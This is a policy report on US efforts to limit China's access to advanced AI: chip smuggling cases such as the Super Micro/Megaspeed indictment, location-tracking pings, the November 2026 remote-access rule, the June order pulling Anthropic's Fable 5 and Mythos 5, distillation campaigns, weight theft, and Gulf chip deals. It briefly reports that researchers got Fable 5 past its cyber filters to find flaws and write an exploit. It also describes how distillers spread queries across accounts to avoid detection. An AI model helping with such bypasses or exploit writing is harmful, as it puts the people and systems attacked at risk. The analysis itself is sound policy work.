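Until Chinese factories can make enough good chips, Chinese companies can smuggle in the American chips they aren't allowed to buy, or rent them in someone else's data centre abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled and rented chips provided just over half of the compute available to China at the end of 2025. Smuggling has always been a crime, but renting was generally lawful until 19 November 2026, and some of it still is.

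### The $2.5 billion server case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send servers full of Nvidia chips to China. They also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who used to manage the company's Taiwan office, and one other person. On 8 December they unsealed a new indictment that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao, Liaw and Chang acted partly for Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that used to buy from Nvidia, and its customers.

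According to Faisal's *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (2026), the servers were worth about $2.5 billion and reportedly contained H200 and B200 chips. Each man faces three counts, for conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) links Shao to more than 1,000 servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be at least 8,000 chips, worth a few hundred million dollars, so the $2.5 billion must cover much more than that minimum.

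Prosecutors allege that Shao used his own companies to conceal who was ordering the servers, and that the conspirators showed American inspectors replicas after the real machines had gone. They also allege that one of his companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Prosecutors have not yet proved any of this in court, and AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Liaw is awaiting trial.

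The indictment appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially connected Megaspeed to smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). But Megaspeed is not a defendant and has denied wrongdoing. The charges don't accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part.

The sums are much larger than in a case from August 2025, when the Justice Department announced the arrest of two Chinese nationals accused of smuggling tens of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs.

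### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

Megaspeed was a big Nvidia customer. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that one of its executives, Alice Huang, helped broker $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

Jensen Huang told lawmakers it was his "firm belief" that Nvidia had broken no American law, according to Combs (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing*. Brian Mast, the Republican who introduced the AI Overwatch Act in the House, was unconvinced, and CBS News quoted him in its headline, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*. Another Republican, Michael McCaul, had already called Huang's alleged actions "borderline espionage", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang faces Congress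 behind closed doors and under oath*.

At the Senate Banking Committee's public hearing two days later, Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list because Megaspeed wouldn't open some boxes. He said he continued the relationship with Alice Huang after that, and after he learned that the authorities in Singapore had detained her. He also said Nvidia found diversion hard to control because the leak was probably at its "customer's customer's customer".

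He had taken a very different position on an earlier trip to Taiwan, when he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasted this claim with a market in Shenzhen where vendors openly sold H100s.

Mast's phrase also matters legally, because under the export rules a company "knows" a fact if it is aware that the fact is highly probable, and officials can infer such knowledge when someone deliberately avoids finding out. A seller that stops asking questions may therefore still be liable. But Congress has so far shown only that Huang had reasons to be suspicious of Megaspeed, which is far from showing that he knew about particular shipments.

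### How many chips get through

Customs records don't list smuggled chips, so analysts have to estimate the number from court cases, press reports and sellers' advertisements, or infer it from the compute that Chinese companies seem to be using. Both methods have a wide margin of error.

The Megaspeed affair offers a rough check on ChinaTalk's figure of about 450,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The calculation below uses guessed prices of $40,000 for an H200 and $60,000 for a B200, including each chip's share of the server.

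| | If all H200s | If all B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Server case, $2.5 billion | 62,500 H100-equivalents | 104,000 |
| Megaspeed's reported deals, $12 billion | 300,000 | 500,000 |

If every server in the New York case reached China, that case would account for between a seventh and a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate. Prosecutors are unlikely to have found so large a share of all smuggling in one case, so the true total may well be higher than 450,000.

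The second row is inconclusive because nobody has shown how many of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Any chips it kept in data centres elsewhere and let Chinese companies use would belong in the estimate of rented compute instead. The two rows may also overlap because, according to the indictment, some of the diverted servers were for Megaspeed.

### Inspectors and customer checks

The simplest remedy is to give BIS more people. If an export officer costs $250,000 a year, a hundred more would cost $25 million a year, or 1 percent of the value of the servers in the New York case. BIS is so small that a hundred officers who only visited data centres would make a noticeable difference.

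Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every machine. Suppose a data centre is meant to hold 1,000 servers and has sent 200 of them to China. An inspector who picks 20 at random and makes each one run a test program has only about a 1 percent chance of failing to notice. But if just 20 servers are missing, the inspector will fail to notice about two-thirds of the time. Spot checks therefore suit the large schemes that matter most. The inspector does have to test the servers rather than just count them, because replicas like the alleged ones could pass a count.

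Checks by the seller cost the government less. Nvidia's decision to stop supplying Megaspeed suggests that they can work, but it came only after Megaspeed had become a very large customer. A seller also has a reason to avoid examining too closely a buyer with billions of dollars to spend. Huang has a point about Nvidia's distance from the final buyer. Nvidia often sells to a server maker, which sells to a data centre company, which may sell to somebody else, and Nvidia has no contract with that last buyer.

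### Tracking the chips

The Chip Security Act, which the House has put in its defence bill, would make exported chips easier to find. Under the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move around abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic on-site audits. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, explains that a company would also have to tell the department if a chip turned up somewhere other than the place named in its licence.

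The most ambitious of these options is a ping. A trusted computer sends a message to the chip, the chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key that only it holds, and the computer measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a computer in Singapore gets its reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

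A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided nobody has extracted its key. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. No reply is also ambiguous, because some legitimate data centres keep their machines off the internet. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says audits could cover those centres.

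If 5,000 chips stop responding to pings, the seller can find out within days and hold back the next 5,000, though pings don't stop smuggled chips from working. In the Megaspeed case, that early warning might have mattered more than any later prosecution.

The industry has given conflicting answers on whether this is practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The Action Fund also points to working prototypes on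 Nvidia chips. On this evidence, the ping looks feasible, though nobody has yet run it across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners want to defeat it.

### Objections to tracking

Nvidia's public objection is about security. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that any hidden control in a chip, whether a kill switch or a backdoor, would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s while keeping a way to read the messages. Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* reports that an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994 and that only one commercial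 phone ever used it. The Center also doubts that location checks would be reliable on a large scale.

The comparison is only partly fair, because the Clipper chip existed to let somebody else read private messages, while a ping reveals where a chip is but not what it is doing. The Action Fund says the companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Still, any software that answers messages from outside gives attackers another target, and owners would have to trust Nvidia to write it well.

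The worry about what might come later is better founded. The bill as introduced in May 2025 also provided for the government to assess and develop additional security mechanisms, according to AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). A foreign buyer could reasonably wonder whether a location check would lead to a remote off switch.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that such fears could send customers to suppliers in countries like France, Germany or Israel. It cites Nvidia's H20 chip. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the H20 contained a backdoor. No tracking law existed then, so Beijing may well make the accusation whatever Congress does. Customers who distrust American chips also have few alternatives for now, since Huawei can't even meet demand in China, so the loss of trust will matter more in the 2030s than next year.

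Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare, and that a year is too long to wait. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the first point is hard to dispute, because the inspector's 20 servers are informative only if the visits are random. The Commerce Department could fix this when it writes the regulations, but it could also satisfy the bill with occasional announced audits and no pings.

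### Why renting was not an export

None of these measures touches rented chips, which are exactly where the paperwork says they are.

In law, an export ordinarily involves moving a machine, a program or technical know-how. A Chinese company that rents time on a cluster in Malaysia sends in its data and gets back results, but the chips stay in Malaysia. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity in this way was outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The opinion made sense when customers were mostly renting ordinary servers. After 2022 it meant that a Chinese company could legally rent time abroad on chips it was barred from importing.

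The House responded by passing the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could require a licence for remote access, as it can for exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The bill would not set a limit on rentals, so BIS would still have to write the rules. It is not one of the three chip measures in the House's defence text.

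### How the November rule works

BIS went ahead without it. Its new rule, which the agency says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed, still regulates the chips, not the rental itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case.

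"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, or about 330 B200s. The trillion-parameter model that took 26 days to train on 100,000 H100s would take more than nine years on 760 H200s. DeepSeek would have needed a licence to rent the 2,000 or so H800s it used to train V3, but a lab willing to wait could do the same training below the limit in a little over two and a half times as long.

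The limit is looser for running models. By the earlier surveillance estimate, 760 H200s could process 10,000 tokens a day from each of about 45 million people. The sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory asked for in 2025 would be about 2 percent of the 760-chip allowance.

BIS also counts "linked" data centres together, meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as one system. An operator that rents 700 H200s to Chinese customers at each of ten linked sites is providing more than nine times the limit, though each site would be below it if they were separate. This rule suits training fairly well, since a large training run needs thousands of chips in constant communication, but separate sites can run copies of a finished model without communicating.

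The rule also applies when an operator buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit. The operator needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) notes that building the chips into foreign equipment doesn't avoid the requirement, because the usual allowance for a small share of American components doesn't apply.

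Operators that were already renting out more than the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". One large exemption from the licence requirement covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos and products that users see, on the ground that they pose less of a threat.

### Five more countries

A separate part of the rule applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to this list. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the Gulf states.

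Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt in the five countries if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for its chips in Malaysia, while an American company operating there generally doesn't. BIS can argue that American companies are easier for it to fine or prosecute. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage in South-East Asia, and the case against Super Micro's co-founder suggests that smuggling can start within an American company.

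The same rule gives a chip factory fewer ways to show that a customer's processor isn't a restricted AI chip when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence for such chips. That makes it harder for a front company in a third country to repeat what Sophgo did at TSMC.

### Legal doubts

The weak point is how the new rule relates to the old opinion. Wiley Rein thinks the rule greatly narrows the earlier position but does not completely reverse it. BIS can argue that it is regulating what happens to a chip, since its regulations have long treated a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer that may need a licence. A data centre owner can reply that the chip is doing the same calculations in the same rack for a different customer, and that BIS said twice that it did not regulate this. The Remote Access Security Act would largely settle the argument.

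Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal "contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 opinion signed contracts and built data centres, and they now have 90 days to seek permission for something they had good reason to think was lawful.

They will find it hard to get a court to decide. The 2018 Act, which let BIS skip the usual round of comments, also exempts the rule from the usual procedure for challenging a regulation in court. The rule is most likely to be tested when a company defends itself against an attempt by BIS to punish it. Companies can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects of those comments.

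### Checking who is renting

Renting is in one respect easier for BIS to police than smuggling, because rented chips stay at a known address, use a lot of electricity and bring in regular payments. If Chinese companies rent a million H100-equivalents, at most about 1,300 arrangements can exceed the 760-chip limit, and probably far fewer do, because large customers rent many more chips than that at a time. Even an agency as small as BIS could look at most of them.

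The rule requires data centres and exporters to find out who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly, but ownership can be hard to trace. An operator can check company registers, but a determined customer can put several companies between itself and the contract, much as prosecutors say Shao did. The exemption for recommender systems creates a second problem, because a customer can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model. The operator knows how many chips the customer is using, but not necessarily what for.

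BIS also has limited power over foreign operators, and can't simply order them to hand over their records. Its main threat is to cut off future chips, which works best on operators that are still growing. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or stricter licensing.

If BIS refuses most applications and the rule holds, Chinese companies could lose access to over a third of the compute available to them at the end of 2025. That would make smuggling more attractive, which is an argument for granting some licences, with limits on what the customer may do. BIS can end a licensed rental in Malaysia by withdrawing the licence, but it can't recall a server that has been smuggled into Shenzhen.

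## Restricting access to the models

A Chinese lab that can't smuggle or rent enough chips can still send questions to American models and train its own model on the answers. It can also try to steal the American models' weights. The US government has used export controls against finished models once, in June 2026, and as a result everyone, including Americans, lost access for 18 days.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

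On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

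At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could have access to either model, inside or outside the United States. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains.

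The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, describing the government's case, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. In Anthropic's later tests, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). If those results are right, a Chinese company was already offering whatever the order kept from China.

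Anthropic was testing its own product and had a great deal of money at stake. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power for research.

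The administration dealt with OpenAI more informally. In late June it asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied but made clear that it would have preferred a normal release. After further government testing, it released the model to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official denying that OpenAI had needed clearance: "No such permission is required or granted."

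Formally, that was correct. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release and ruled out compulsory licensing. But the letter to Anthropic came only ten days after the order, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular product. BIS has sent such letters to chip companies for years. This one cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Gizmodo noted that it didn't mention cybersecurity. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the use of the military intelligence rule odd, because the order applied to every foreign national and not just to people from those countries.

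A model's weights are the easiest part to fit into export law because they are a file that can be copied and sent abroad. But ordinary users receive only the model's answers. BIS had long treated rented computing as a service outside its rules, and using a model over the internet looks much the same. Commerce could argue that a user who asks enough questions can extract much of the information in the model. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules on releasing software to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

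Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks Commerce might do better by treating particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the filters didn't work, which was the point in dispute.

Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, which left the court with much less to decide. The Remote Access Security Act could give BIS firmer authority, but the Senate hasn't passed it.

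A ban on foreign nationals also affects the labs' own research, because a lab could lose some of the people it needs to fix the fault that worried the government. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs were born abroad, and conclude that such a ban locks most engineers out of their own company's models. That overstates the effect, because the rules don't count American citizens or permanent residents as foreign, wherever they were born.

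### Whether cut-offs push users to Chinese models

Foreign governments reacted mostly to learning that Washington could switch the models off. The European Commission said that such export controls "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). At a G7 meeting on 17 June, President Emmanuel Macron explored a way for "trusted partners" to keep their access.

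Zhipu began rolling out GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promised "technical access without borders". In *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door*, Park calls this deliberate positioning. Rio de Janeiro's city government released a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese lab Sakana advertised its own model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these announcements as responses to the order. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and a model that size takes months to prepare, so the order could have changed Zhipu's timing and marketing but not its decision to build the model.

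The usage figures don't show that the order moved many customers either. Chinese models' rise on OpenRouter began in late 2024. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open-weight models rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, four months before the order. Price is a simpler explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* gives GLM-5.2's price as about $4.40 per million output tokens, against $50 for Fable 5.

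The order probably matters more to buyers who plan years ahead. A hospital or ministry can tolerate a slightly weaker model more easily than one that may suddenly become unavailable. If it downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, neither Washington nor Beijing can switch the model off. That gives Chinese developers an advantage as long as their open models are better than anyone else's.

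In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) accepts restrictions on hostile governments and on clearly military abilities, but objects to restricting everybody else. The June order did the opposite of what he recommends. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, so the foreigners who lost legitimate access were mostly in countries that Washington wants as customers. Exempting allies would have done less damage to goodwill, but Anthropic would still have needed a way to check where its users came from.

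### What distillation can transfer

To distill a stronger model, a lab writes many questions and tasks, sends them to that model, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to produce the rest. This is the same as ordinary training, except that another model wrote the text. Companies also distill their own large models into small, cheap ones.

US agencies describe Chinese campaigns of billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. Suppose a lab collects five million answers of 1,000 tokens each. At Fable 5's price, the five billion tokens would cost $250,000. Training the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example once on these answers would take about 12 minutes on 100,000 H100s. The lab would still need to do the original training, which took 26 days on the same chips, because a model has to be fairly capable before it can learn much from the answers.

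Distillation saves little of the computing used in the first stage of training. It mainly saves the later work of finding out how to solve hard problems, which otherwise means paying experts or letting the model make millions of attempts. Labs still need chips to run the finished model, and Anthropic says they also need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. TechRadar's claim that distillation doesn't need the restricted chips is reasonable for a small model with a narrow task, but not for a rival to Fable 5.

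Answers are also easier to copy than the reasoning that produced them. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who analysed more than 60 Chinese papers on the subject, told Reuters that teaching a model the reasoning behind an answer "is much harder". The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, thinks distilled models can be similar to the originals and cheaper, but don't match their full abilities. A lab also can't distil a model without access to it, so one that relied entirely on distillation would always have to wait for another lab's next release.

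### How much of China's progress it explains

Just Security traces the evidence to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In early 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling their models on a large scale, and Google reported similar attempts against Gemini. When the White House made the charge in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

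The most detailed accusation came in September from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and listed the models the firms had used. DeepSeek's alleged sources included four versions of Claude and five of ChatGPT. The agencies concluded that distillation is "the core" of these companies' strategy, and that Beijing tacitly encourages it without directing it.

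The dates give some reason to doubt the strongest version of this claim. Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, including Fable 5, for Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. But when K3 came out on 16 July, Fable 5 had been publicly available for a total of only about 18 days, three in June and 15 in July. Fable 5 may have helped finish K3, but it can't explain most of what K3 can do. Moonshot had more time to use the other 17 models.

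In November Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique, which doesn't fit well with the embassy's blanket denial in April.

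The technique is standard, and American and Chinese labs learn from each other's models. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Sequoia cites the American lab Thinking Machines, which used synthetic data to train its Inkling model, as an example of Western labs learning from Chinese models. The difference is that Chinese developers publish these weights for others to use, while the leading American companies forbid customers to build competing models from their models' answers.

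On the evidence so far, distillation is an important shortcut for Chinese labs, but nobody has shown that it is the main reason they are close to American labs. Blocking it would be a better test, because the gap should widen within a few months if the official is right. No company has yet blocked distillation well enough to test this.

### Blocking distillation

Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that these campaigns are illegal and to make it easier for American labs to share warnings with one another and with the government. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved a bill on the subject. Fudan University says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The university sees the accusations as a new round of technology controls.

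Legal penalties have limited force against companies in China. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, and the agencies still named it in September. Sanctions could hurt a lab more if it wants American customers or investors, and a clear law would help against resellers outside China.

The campaigns are hard to catch because they can look like normal use. If a lab spreads the five million questions over 20,000 accounts and 90 days, each account asks fewer than three a day. The company has to notice what the accounts have in common, such as payment details or unusually similar questions. According to the agencies, Chinese firms make this harder by spreading requests across cloud providers and third-party services, where they mix with real customers' requests. Sharing warnings between companies would help, since a network that Anthropic closes may move to OpenAI.

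Stricter identity checks would also help, and would let providers enforce a ban on some nationalities without closing the service to everyone. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June to say that it may collect citizenship data. But each extra check inconveniences honest customers, and a front company with genuine documents can pass it.

Companies can also hide a model's reasoning and show only its answers. Anyone copying the model then has to reconstruct the reasoning, but users find it harder to check the work. Limiting the best models to a few vetted partners would protect them far better, but companies would give up most of the revenue. This is easiest to justify for a short period and a specific danger, as when Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. It is a poor way to keep a lead for years, because companies need revenue from customers to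 fund the next model.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who gets the weights gets the whole model, including abilities that the company's filters would block. The theft can also happen before release. The trillion-parameter model's terabyte of weights would fit on a portable drive, and sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights to ten megabits per second, the same transfer takes nine days, which gives security staff much longer to notice it.

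Insiders, as well as hackers, are a danger. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anyone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it, but a few servers are enough for one copy.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the export control list for the first time, in January 2025. It covered closed models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, so the trillion-parameter model, at 9 × 10²⁵, would have fallen just below the threshold. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply, and BIS formally removed the weight control in November 2026.

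The control would have governed where an American company could lawfully send its weights, such as to a data centre abroad. It wouldn't have stopped theft, which was already illegal, so its loss matters more for overseas data centres. The loss also partly explains why Commerce improvised in June. The department had no enforceable category for models, so it had to write a letter to one company.

### China's draft controls and open weights

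On 16 October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, an October AsiaOne article, reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

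This is nearly the reverse of the June order, which cut off foreign customers even though the model weights had not moved. Beijing would control the installation of models abroad but let foreign customers use them remotely. The Chinese approach is easier to apply, because physically installing a model in another country doesn't raise BIS's difficulties over what counts as an export. It also lets Chinese companies keep earning money from foreign users.

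The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The exemption is unavoidable, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. But even simplified licensing would let Beijing refuse the next release. Anthropic has observed that Chinese labs already seem to be keeping more of their best models to themselves. If Beijing encouraged that, foreign users worried about American cut-offs would have fewer good models to download, which would weaken much of the argument that American restrictions drive them to China.

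American law also largely doesn't restrict published software, so once a company releases a model's weights, neither it nor its government can control who uses them. Users can also train away the model's safeguards. The hardware is still scarce, however. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 needs ten H100s just to hold one copy, and a country that wants to serve it to millions of people needs thousands.

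## Placing American chips in the Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar want to buy hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and they have the money and energy to run them. All three host American forces, but they also trade heavily with China, and their rulers face no elections. The US government has to decide how many chips they may have, who will own and use them, and on what conditions.

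### What the Gulf states offer and what they want

The Gulf states' most obvious asset is capital. MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investor, raised $49 billion for an AI fund in July 2026 and is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

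The Gulf's other attraction is energy, because many American sites are short of electricity. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* describes plans to run a vast AI campus in Abu Dhabi on nuclear, solar and gas power. American cloud companies could serve nearly half the world's population from there with little network delay.

The Gulf's reputation for building quickly is harder to confirm. Workers began clearing land for the campus's first two buildings in June 2025 and had finished both by December 2026, about 18 months later. The National (2025) had reported that more than 5,000 people were on the site and that this first phase was promised for the third quarter of 2026. A similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, ran more than a year late, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*.

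The Gulf governments want income that doesn't depend on oil. In EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, Peng Xiao, chief executive of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, presents AI services as a possible export. The governments also want protection, on the theory that Washington will defend the Gulf if Google, Microsoft and OpenAI depend on it. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations told Semafor that AI is "the mother of all insurance policies".

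So far, the Gulf states' security ties with the United States have helped them get American chips more than access to chips has helped them get American protection. Washington gave Qatar a non-binding security guarantee after Iran struck Doha in June 2025, when the Gulf's large AI projects had barely begun. In 2026 the UAE helped the United States in its war with Iran, and Washington cited that help when it relaxed the chip rules in July.

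### From licence limits to licence-free sales

In late 2023 the Biden administration effectively stopped Nvidia from sending its best chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Both countries had close technology ties with Chinese firms, and Washington feared the chips would end up in China. According to *Trump's AI thaw*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, major projects stalled and Chinese companies offered Gulf governments AI platforms with few or no limits on their use.

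G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The company then cut ties with Huawei, removed its Huawei equipment and moved work to Microsoft's cloud. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. Microsoft also got the right to audit how G42 used its technology, under what Microsoft described as a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments.

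The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have replaced this kind of bargain with a formula based on three tiers of countries. Close allies could import chips freely, embargoed countries such as China could import none, and everyone else, including the Gulf states and Israel, got a quota. The basic quota for each country was 790 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 50,000 H100s. The Washington Examiner put the quota at 350,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, which is close to the roughly 320,000 that the rule allowed a single company that had passed a security review. Approved American cloud companies could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

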